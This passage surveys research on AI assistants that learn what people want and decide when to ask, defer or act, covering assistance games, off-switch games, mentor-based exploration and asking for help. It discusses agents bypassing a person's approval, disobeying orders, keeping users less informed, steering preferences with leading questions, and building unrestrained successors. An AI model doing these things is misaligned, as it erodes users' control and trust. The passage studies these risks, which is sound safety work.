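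Woodward and colleagues then replaced the trained partner with ten people in a version of the game with lemons and plums. Each person played 20 games alone and 20 with an assistant. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, compared with 4.6 when an assistant played with the agent it had trained with. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, people did as well as the trained partner. The assistant could learn only from signals that had emerged in training, so it might not understand a person who tried to steer it in some other way. Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with many partners.

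Later work based the training partner on people. *AssistanceZero* warns that partners built only by reinforcement learning or planning, like the one in the fruit game, can behave very differently from people.

### Learning from a broken block

*AssistanceZero* studies a person and an assistant building a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person knows what the house should look like. The assistant can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, but it can't ask questions. Both players gain 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the goal and lose 1 point for each action that takes it further away. Breaking a misplaced block earns back the point lost by placing it, so apart from discounting, a mistake that someone fixes wastes only time.

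Even so, a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the reward also depended on what the simulated person did, so it was hard for the assistant to learn whether its own actions had helped. Rewarding it only for its own actions and for correct blocks helped slightly, but it still built only 7 per cent of the house.

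*AssistanceZero* separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, suggests actions, and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Each training game gives the network more examples of how people's actions relate to the houses they want. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The pair also completed more of the house than the builder did alone.

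The choice of simulated builder mattered. The researchers recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, and an experienced player helped in half of the sessions. They compared eight models of how people build. Models that only maximised the reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning built at a human pace, and the assistant trained with it worked well with most of the other models.

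The assistant also learned from corrections without any special training for them. In one game, it built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. Because the network had seen many houses, it could infer the height of the whole wall from that one block. The assistant learned from other actions in the same way. When the person marked out the edge of a foundation, it dug out the middle.

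The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. Players placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several players were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections.

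The game made mistakes easy to notice and fix. Players could display the finished house as a transparent outline over the building site, so a misplaced block stood out, and breaking it took a single action. Few tasks come with such a clear picture of the right result. The study also could not compare corrections with questions, because the assistant could not ask any. *AssistanceZero* proposes training language models in the same kind of game, with chat messages as the actions. An assistant could then learn when to ask a question and when to act and wait for a correction.

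## What if the person does not know the answer, or gives a wrong one?

Questions, corrections and vetoes all rely on the person knowing something the agent doesn't. In the calendar model, the user gave a wrong answer by accident one time in ten, and the noise term in the off-switch theorem represents a person's errors in much the same way. Real users also give unhelpful answers for reasons that asking again won't fix. A user may never have tried the alternative, may not see what the assistant sees, or may be thinking about another part of the task. The assistant's question may also have swayed her.

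### Finding out together

Suppose the assistant wants to reserve an hour a day for the user's writing and asks whether she prefers mornings or afternoons. She has always written in the afternoon, and 60 per cent of those sessions go well. She has never tried mornings, and any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. She honestly says "afternoons", because mornings have an expected success rate of only 50 per cent. The assistant learns nothing new about mornings from her answer. Over 50 afternoons, she can expect 30 good sessions.

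If the assistant books five mornings first and she keeps mornings only if at least four go well, she can expect 32.3 good sessions. She can expect to lose half a good session in the first week of the trial and gain about 2.8 later. The trial also makes the question worth asking, because she now knows something about mornings to tell the assistant.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a robot that helps someone who is still learning what she likes. Each round has three steps:

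1. The person suggests one of several options, based on what she has experienced so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. She finds out how good that option was, but the robot doesn't.

If the person already knows what she likes and suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can simply choose the option she has suggested most often. For example, if she suggests the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, and that option is better by 0.2 points a round, the robot loses at most about 10 points in total, however long the game lasts. When she is still learning, the expected loss grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

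The robot can still help if she most often suggests the option with the best average result so far. It must make sure she tries every option again and again, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. The robot makes her explore more than she would alone and smooths out her random choices.

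A robot that only follows her most frequent suggestion can do lasting harm. Suppose mornings would go well 80 per cent of the time, but her first morning goes badly, which happens one time in five. If she always suggests whatever has the better record, she suggests afternoons, and the robot books afternoons from then on. She loses an average of 0.2 good sessions a day, or 50 over 250 working days. The robot takes her suggestions as evidence that she prefers afternoons, when they reflect one bad morning.

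Chan and colleagues measured this loss in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained neural networks to act as the robot alongside several kinds of simulated learner. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward compared with the person acting alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
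| Best record so far, with occasional random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favours options that could plausibly be very good | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Approximate training caused the small loss with the near-optimal learner. After five suggestions from some of these learners, a robot that assumed the person already knew what she liked had a worse estimate of her rewards than at the start.

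The second learner in the table does badly alone because she keeps returning to poor options. But with a robot's help she can do as well as the best possible learner, because her next suggestion always reveals whether the last result was good. Among the learners tested, those whose choices revealed more about the best option were easier to help. A user who reacts plainly to each trial may therefore be easier to help than one who is better at working out for herself what she likes.

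In another version, the robot moves first in each round and either picks an option or lets her pick. The trained robot began by trying the options evenly so that she could learn about them. It then watched her choose for a while, and finally kept to the option it judged best. It tried options for her only when its model of her included learning.

Helping in this way gives up some reward early on, and the person has to experience the poor options. It also requires a good model of how she learns. The first learner in the table benefited only from a robot with exactly the right model, though a robot trained on that learner also helped the next three. Chan and colleagues tested no real people, and the options in their experiments never change or affect one another. They found the robot's behaviour by training networks against simulated learners, which leaves open how a designer should build the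 idea into a working assistant.

### When the agent has seen something the person hasn't

A person may know exactly what she wants and still make a poor decision because she lacks a fact that only the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) adds this possibility to the off-switch game. As in the original game, the agent can act, wait for her decision or switch itself off, and both players receive the same payoff, but each player now sees only part of the situation.

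In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent writes code that suits one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
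| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs old-version code at once and waits only when it has written new-version code, she can infer from the request that the code is for the new version. The expected payoff then rises to 1.75, the best the pair can do without messages. The agent acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

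An agent can always defer to the person without loss if it has no useful information that she lacks, and it never needs to defer if she has no useful information that it lacks. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions, the agent always waits if she sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge lets them divide the work better, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3.

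Garber and colleagues prove that letting the agent send limited messages can also reduce deference. In an invented example of this, an assistant has prepared one of three plans, X, Y or Z, and the user is in one of three situations. The assistant knows only the plan and the user knows only the situation. All nine combinations are equally likely.

| Her situation | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
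| 1 | −2 | +4 | +3 |
| 2 | +4 | −2 | +3 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Without messages, the assistant should always ask. She allows the plan in situations 1 and 2, and the expected payoff is 10/9. If the assistant can send one of two words with its request and still always asks, the payoff is at most 12/9, because two words can't distinguish three plans. It does better to carry out Z without asking, which leaves the two words to tell her whether a request concerns X or Y and raises the payoff to 13/9. With three words it can name the plan, so it should go back to always asking, and the payoff is 14/9.

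Garber and colleagues argue that an agent can be a concern even if it bypasses the person only when doing so maximises her payoffs, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about.

Requiring the agent to always wait would keep her in control but reduce the expected payoff in the file example from 1.75 to 1. If the agent can instead report everything it has seen, it can always defer to her and the payoff rises to 2. But the model assigns no penalty to messages and approvals, while a real user would have to read the reports. If she doesn't consider what the agent's request implies, giving her more information can even lower the payoff, so an agent could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

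### Orders that may be mistakes

When a person sometimes gives orders that are bad for her, a robot can improve on them by learning what she is trying to achieve. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that always obeys. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights.

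If its model of the person is correct, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her, and better unless she is perfectly rational. The gain comes entirely from disobeying her. As the robot learns the weights, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her. If she is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

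These results change if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the calendar assistant describes meetings only by length and assumes that her liking for them rises or falls steadily with length. She can attend a meeting of 15, 30 or 60 minutes and asks for the 30-minute one because her manager will be there. Under the assistant's assumption, the middle option can't be the single best, so it concludes that she made a mistake and books another meeting. An assistant that also recorded who attends could have made sense of her order.

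Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions. A robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

They also recommend the *maximum likelihood* estimate, which picks the weights that make her orders most probable and ignores the robot's prior beliefs. This estimate ranks the actions the same way whatever level of noise the robot assumes in her orders, so a wrong assumption about how rational she is does no harm. It also makes the robot at least as willing to obey her first order as any other method that estimates her weights and acts on them. If its model is correct, though, the robot gets less value this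 way than from exact Bayesian updating.

The robot can use this willingness to obey first orders to test its own model. It obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. With the right features, it nearly always would have. If it often wouldn't have, it is probably missing a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But it carries out the person's mistaken orders during the first ten rounds, and if it fails the test, it gives up any later chance to improve on her orders. As Carey objected, the test also catches only some kinds of error.

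### Drawing attention to what was missed

People also make mistakes because their attention is limited. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then learns a fairly accurate weight for distance from the laptop and a misleading one for distance from people. If it asks for another demonstration, the person has to repeat a task they have already struggled with.

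In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about the neglected features instead. An earlier method uses patterns in the demonstrations to sort the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, with a language model identifying the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person two movements at a time and asks which she prefers, choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain. This criterion can favour irrelevant questions, but here most of the remaining uncertainty is about features that matter and that she taught badly, so the questions focus on those.

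The robot can also say which features it is unsure about and ask her to focus on them. In the mug example, it would show her two movements that differ mainly in their distance from people and ask her to focus on that distance.

In simulations of a robot arm, the movements that the robot rated best had a higher true value with the edited belief than with standard preference questions. The gain was 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten, and the largest in any setting was about 31 per cent. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer and reported less workload. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions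 showed no significant preference.

Directing a person's attention to one feature means her answers don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features herself. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so.

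The method also depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards good information and has to ask more questions to recover it. The user study gave the robot the correct sorting, so it tested the robot's questions and explanations but not its ability to sort the features.

### Questions with no single right answer

Some people hesitate because neither option is better for them overall. Suppose the user must choose between a project meeting and a free afternoon. The meeting scores 8 for visibility at work and 2 for rest, and the free afternoon scores 3 for visibility and 8 for rest. If she gives visibility a weight of w and rest 1 − w, the meeting scores higher overall when w is above 0.545. But she has no fixed weight, and if w varies from day to day around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the meeting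 about one time in three.

An assistant that assumes a single fixed objective will conclude that she chooses wrongly a third of the time, because the free afternoon is slightly better on average. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, that a fully rational person who has to choose between options she can't rank will look noisily rational, and that the apparent noise is greatest where her aims conflict. A robot that is certain of a person's objective has no reason to consult her if she makes mistakes, so forcing her to choose can weaken its reason to defer. Language model developers usually force such choices when they collect training data, by having raters say which of two answers is better.

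They propose letting the person say that she can't compare the options and having the robot learn several utilities instead of one. If she is rational, deferring is then never *dominated*, meaning no other move is better for her by all of her utilities. This holds even if the robot is certain of her utilities, as long as messages carry no penalty.

This guarantee is weaker than saying that deferring is best. When her aims conflict, the robot can't rank its own moves either, so it stays undecided. In the model, she keeps things as they are unless a new option is better on every count, so she never accepts a change that gives up a little rest for a lot of visibility. Learning several utilities is also harder than learning one, and Benavoli and colleagues expect the extra uncertainty to make the robot defer more often, which takes more of her time. They advise a person who values her supervisory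 role not to penalise the robot for messages, but she still has to spend time answering them.

"I can't choose" can also mean that the options are too similar to tell apart, in which case the assistant can pick either one and she loses very little. If she can't choose because her aims conflict, she may lose a lot of something she cares about whichever option it picks. So an assistant that allows this reply still has to find out which she means.

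### When the question changes the answer

An assistant can affect an answer by how it asks. The user in the earlier example wants her hours back with probability 0.7 and wants to be seen with probability 0.3. She answers a neutral question truthfully, so she says "yes, decline" 70 per cent of the time. If the assistant instead asks, "Shall I decline the status meetings, as most busy people do?", 95 per cent of such users say yes. An assistant that scores every yes as +4 expects 3.8 from the leading question and 2.8 from the neutral one. But the leading question is worth only 0.7 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.3 to her, because a quarter of such users say yes and then miss meetings they wanted to attend.

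*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn an objective while pursuing it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards an objective that is easy to satisfy, or refuse to learn at all. It may also choose an action that is worse under every objective it considers possible. For example, if the leading question also annoyed the user, lowering the score by half a point whatever she wanted, the assistant would still expect 3.3 from it and prefer it to the neutral question.

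They define two properties that rule out steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push it towards an easier objective. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns the objective only by learning facts about its environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process is uninfluenceable if the set of possible environments is large enough.

A Bayesian assistant has this protection if it accounts for how its wording affects the answer. Nearly everyone says yes to the leading question, so after a yes, the probability it assigns to her wanting the hours back rises only from 0.70 to 0.74. It correctly values the leading question at 1.3 and asks the neutral one instead.

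However, the assistant must judge the effect of its wording correctly. If it thinks a leading question is neutral, it has the same reason to ask the question as before. There must also be a fact about what she wants that doesn't depend on what the assistant does, which isn't the case for a taste she acquires because of the assistant.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the second assumption. In its model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does, so she can judge the same event differently before and after the change. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

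Suppose that in January a user wants time for research. If the assistant protects that time, she values each month at 5 points, or 60 over the year. If it fills her days with meetings instead, she dislikes the first two months, valuing each at −3, then gets used to the meetings and values each of the remaining ten months at 8. The year of meetings is worth 74 if each month is scored by what she wants at the time, so an assistant that maximises this total will fill her days with meetings. If every month is scored by what she wanted in January, that year is worth −36.

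A designer can remove the assistant's incentive to change her wishes by using her January wishes throughout, but the assistant would then resist changes of mind that she reached for good reasons of her own. Forbidding any action that might change her wishes would also forbid useful trials. In the writing example, the assistant books five mornings, and afterwards she asks for mornings. She may have discovered that mornings suited her all along, or the assistant may have changed her habits. Her request alone doesn't show which.

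## What if a trial cannot be undone?

If a week of writing in the mornings goes badly, the user can go back to afternoons, but some trials can't be undone. Suppose she has a weekly slot at a physiotherapy clinic with a long waiting list, and the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she wants to give it up. As with the status calls, giving it up saves her 10 minutes a week if she wants that and loses her 20 if she doesn't. But the clinic won't give the slot back, so a mistake loses her 20 minutes in every remaining week.

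Over N weeks, cancelling without asking has an expected value of 7N − 6N = N minutes. Asking first is worth 7N minutes if she answers correctly, before subtracting the burden of the question, so the question is worth up to 6N minutes, or five hours over fifty weeks. For the status calls, the limit stayed at 6 minutes however long the meetings continued, because the assistant could stop after one failure. If she answers correctly only nine times in ten, the limit for the clinic slot is still 4.7N minutes. Even then, the assistant should respect a "no" for any N.

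### Why trying everything fails

This assistant at least knows that cancelling is permanent, but an agent that learns only by trial has no such warning. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Kosoy calls the state that gives 0 a *trap*, because nothing the agent does later can make up for entering it. Any rule for choosing the first move picks the action that leads to the trap at least half the time in one of the two worlds, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

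Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem. Some require that the agent can always get back to any earlier state, and others assume it is restarted after every attempt. A third group judges the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck at 0 reward forever counts as behaving perfectly.

Exploring less and less often doesn't help much. Suppose that from round 2 the agent tries a particular untested action with probability 1/t in round t. The chance that it hasn't tried the action by the end of round T is 1/T, which is 1 per cent after 100 rounds. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the chance that it never tries the action is one half. But the agent can't tell a fatal action from an excellent one in advance, so it has the same chance of never trying an excellent one.

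Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They consider agents that are certain to eventually behave as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so for any event, including the agent's own destruction, either the event eventually happens or after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because in the real world even a pen gives a person that ability. The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to earn almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring.

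To avoid this problem, their agent, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a *mentor*, a person or policy that can take over decisions and is assumed to choose safely. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero. It aims only to match or outperform the mentor, rather than to reach the best possible behaviour.

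### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Kosoy's agent can also let the mentor act for a round and watch what she does, and Kosoy bounds how often it needs to do this. The agent starts with a finite list of H hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The world has finitely many states and actions. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take a best long-run action with at least some small probability ε, but she can otherwise be quite bad at the task. If there are no traps, even a mentor who chooses at random meets these conditions.

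The agent works in blocks of rounds.

1. At the start of a block, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its belief and plans the best behaviour under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows that the mentor might take the same action. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the round.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

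Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Otherwise, a one-in-a-million hypothesis could make it delegate. In the example with two worlds, one delegation is enough, because if the mentor takes *a*, the agent can rule out the world in which *a* leads to the trap.

Kosoy measures the horizon by R = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of rounds that matter under the discount factor γ. The number of delegations grows as R^(1/4) and total regret as R^(3/4). If the horizon becomes sixteen times longer, the agent delegates twice as many times in total and its average regret per round halves.

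The bound on delegations comes from the information each one provides. When the agent delegates because its planned action might be unsafe, it assigns probability at least η to hypotheses in which the mentor takes that action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses in which she never does. Watching her therefore provides information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln H, so it can delegate no more than about ln H/(ηε) times. Kosoy lets η shrink as R^(−1/4), which gives the growth rate above. The probability that the agent drops the true hypothesis by mistake is at most about ηH, which also shrinks as the horizon grows.

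The bound on regret also grows as H^(3/2), where H is the number of hypotheses, so it is 1,000 times larger for 100 hypotheses than for one. Someone has to write a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent meant to avoid disasters nobody thought to describe. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share β of its belief, for example 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best. The method allows an infinite list of models and a world that never repeats itself.

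An agent like this would never explore by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It defers whenever the worst-case value of every plan is zero. It also samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, calculates how much reward the mentor would get under those models, and defers if that exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They give no rate, so the mentor might be needed for a hundred rounds or a billion.

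Their safety theorem covers any disaster that a computer could recognise from the record of events within set limits on time and memory. The proof pairs the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until the disaster happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. Before the disaster, both models predict everything the agent sees equally well, so Bayes' rule keeps their probabilities in a fixed ratio. If β is high enough, the twin always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the disaster then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks a different plan or defers.

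Suppose the true model has probability 0.6 and the twin is a twentieth as likely, at 0.03. With β = 0.98, the agent has to include the twin, because the models it leaves out have a total probability below 0.02. With β = 0.95, it may leave the twin out and lose its protection. So the designers don't need to describe the disaster, but they have to guess how pessimistic the agent needs to be.

The mentor only has to avoid causing a disaster herself, which is easier than spotting every dangerous plan an agent might propose. The agent also does more than imitate her. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the first.

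*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) added the missing rate with a simpler design. The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes the next step whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability x to getting −L forever, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)x, so the mentor takes over by the time x reaches 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 2 per cent for L = 99 and 0.2 per cent for L = 999.

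The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from her. The expected number of safety takeovers stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. Over T rounds, the number of exploratory rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). The number of rounds in which the best available mentor would do noticeably better than the agent grows at nearly the same rate. The share of rounds spent exploring therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule puts a mentor in charge of roughly a fifth of rounds near round one million and about 3 per cent near round one billion.

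Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent is never the first to cause a given event if L is large enough for the event's complexity, the length of the shortest program that detects it. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required, and the upper limit on safety takeovers rises in proportion to L. Protecting against a disaster that is ten bits more complex could therefore require about a thousand times as many takeovers.

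The agent is untested, and its exact form cannot be computed. It treats good surprises like bad ones, so it can't achieve a result that would be new to its mentors too. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Keeping a belief over whole models of the world is usually intractable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares situations directly instead. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. The agent never sees these chances. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what she would do. The goal is for the gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's to shrink to zero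 as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

In general, no agent can do both. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies between sections with no pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is never in danger.

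Plaut and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. First, the mentor's behaviour must come from a class of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, which rules out a separate arbitrary choice for every section. Second, they assume *local generalisation*, meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds risk of at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

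The agent uses a standard algorithm that gives each candidate policy a weight. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with her. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and follows it only if the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks her.

With n features describing each situation and a precision setting ε, the weights limit the number of mistakes to about Tε, and the similarity check limits the risk of each mistake to about ε^(1/n). The total added risk is then about Tε^(1 + 1/n), which vanishes if ε shrinks fast enough as T grows, but a smaller ε means more questions. With the paper's choice of ε, the survival gap is about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million rounds. It leaves out constants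 and logarithms, so only the trend is informative.

| Features (n) | Questions in a million rounds | Gap in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten features, the agent asks in most rounds and the guarantee is still nearly worthless.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to tasks in which the agent must also earn rewards, its actions change what happens next, and nobody resets it. They show that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much as the mentor in these tasks. Unlike Kosoy, they allow infinitely many states, so the agent can't ask once about each one. But their agent is only guaranteed to match its mentor, while Kosoy's can become nearly optimal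 by learning from a mediocre one. More features slow learning here too. Halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about four million times as many with ten.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these results depend on the mentor, because the methods treat whatever the mentor does as safe. Suppose the assistant handles insurance renewals for ten properties and asks a colleague of the user about the first, and he wrongly says that the cover can lapse. There is no fire that month, so the assistant sees nothing wrong and lets the other nine policies lapse. If it had trusted him less, it would have asked again.

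Small risks also add up. A mentor who is safe in 999 rounds out of 1,000 has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely, and an agent that matches her has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is nearly always safe in some high-stakes use, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

The mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent can instead do nothing, which always gives a reward of 0, or act, which can give a reward of up to 1 or a loss of any size. If every new situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn when acting is better than doing nothing, and its average loss may not shrink. If situations keep arriving from the same source, an agent that acts only when the case looks familiar enough can still learn. As in the table, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features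 grows.

An assistant can also mistake a new case for a familiar one. Suppose it records only the length and type of each appointment. The user once told it to cancel a half-hour check-up with a dentist who rebooks freely. The next half-hour check-up is at a clinic that drops patients who cancel. The two look identical to the assistant, so it cancels without asking. If one in 200 of these apparently identical appointments is at such a clinic, an assistant that cancels 200 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting the user dropped at least once.

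Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot that was missing features obeyed too little. Here, a missing feature also keeps the robot from recognizing that it needs to ask. The designer can add features to distinguish the dentist from the clinic, but each one increases n and therefore the number of questions.

### Waiting with the options open

An agent that can't get an answer yet may be able to postpone the irreversible step. Suppose the user will be away for four weeks and will say on her return whether she wants the physiotherapy slot. Over fifty weeks, cancelling now is worth 50 minutes on average, while waiting for her answer is worth 7 × 46 = 322 minutes. Waiting would still be better if she were away for up to 42 weeks. If the clinic returned slots on request, cancelling at once would be worth 344 minutes, so the assistant should cancel without waiting for her return.

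Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls a problem like this, where the assistant receives the objective later, a *delayed specification assistance game*. Waiting can require action. For example, if the clinic drops patients who miss three sessions in a row, the assistant has to ask the clinic to hold the patient's slot.

Turner also studies agents that pursue a goal their designers will later correct. A factory robot with the wrong reward function may break expensive equipment, and correcting the function won't repair it. His method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, the agent behaved cautiously and effectively even when these other goals were randomly generated, because breaking something usually affects many goals. The penalty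 also applies to permanent changes that the person wants, so it can't replace finding out what she wants.

### Learning to use a help button

In practice, an agent often has to recognise for itself that a situation is risky. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table where the arm can't reach it. The algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. It needed less training experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. The robot could not undo these states itself, but a person could, for example by putting the object back.

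In an early experiment, *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could work out when to ask for help without being told which situations were risky. The agent saw handwritten digits and chose among ten labels and a request for help. A correct label earned a reward of 1, a wrong label earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. An agent that estimated its chances accurately should therefore ask whenever its best guess was less than 25 per cent likely to be right.

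After training on digits, the agent saw pictures of clothing, for which no label could be right. A single neural network, choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, in different random orders and from different starting points. All the networks learned that asking for help earns a reward of 0.25, but their predictions differed on the reward for labelling a boot a 3 or a 7. The cautious agent repeatedly sampled 20 of these networks and improved its choice according to the one that predicted the lowest reward for it.

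When this agent chose its action for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters. The letters it labelled tended to look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. It asked for help on only 2 per cent of ordinary digits, and accuracy stayed between 96 and 99 per cent. When it had to find one policy for all the unfamiliar pictures together, it asked on 29 per cent of the clothing and about 6 per cent of the letters, because it then guarded against networks that were pessimistic on average across the whole set.

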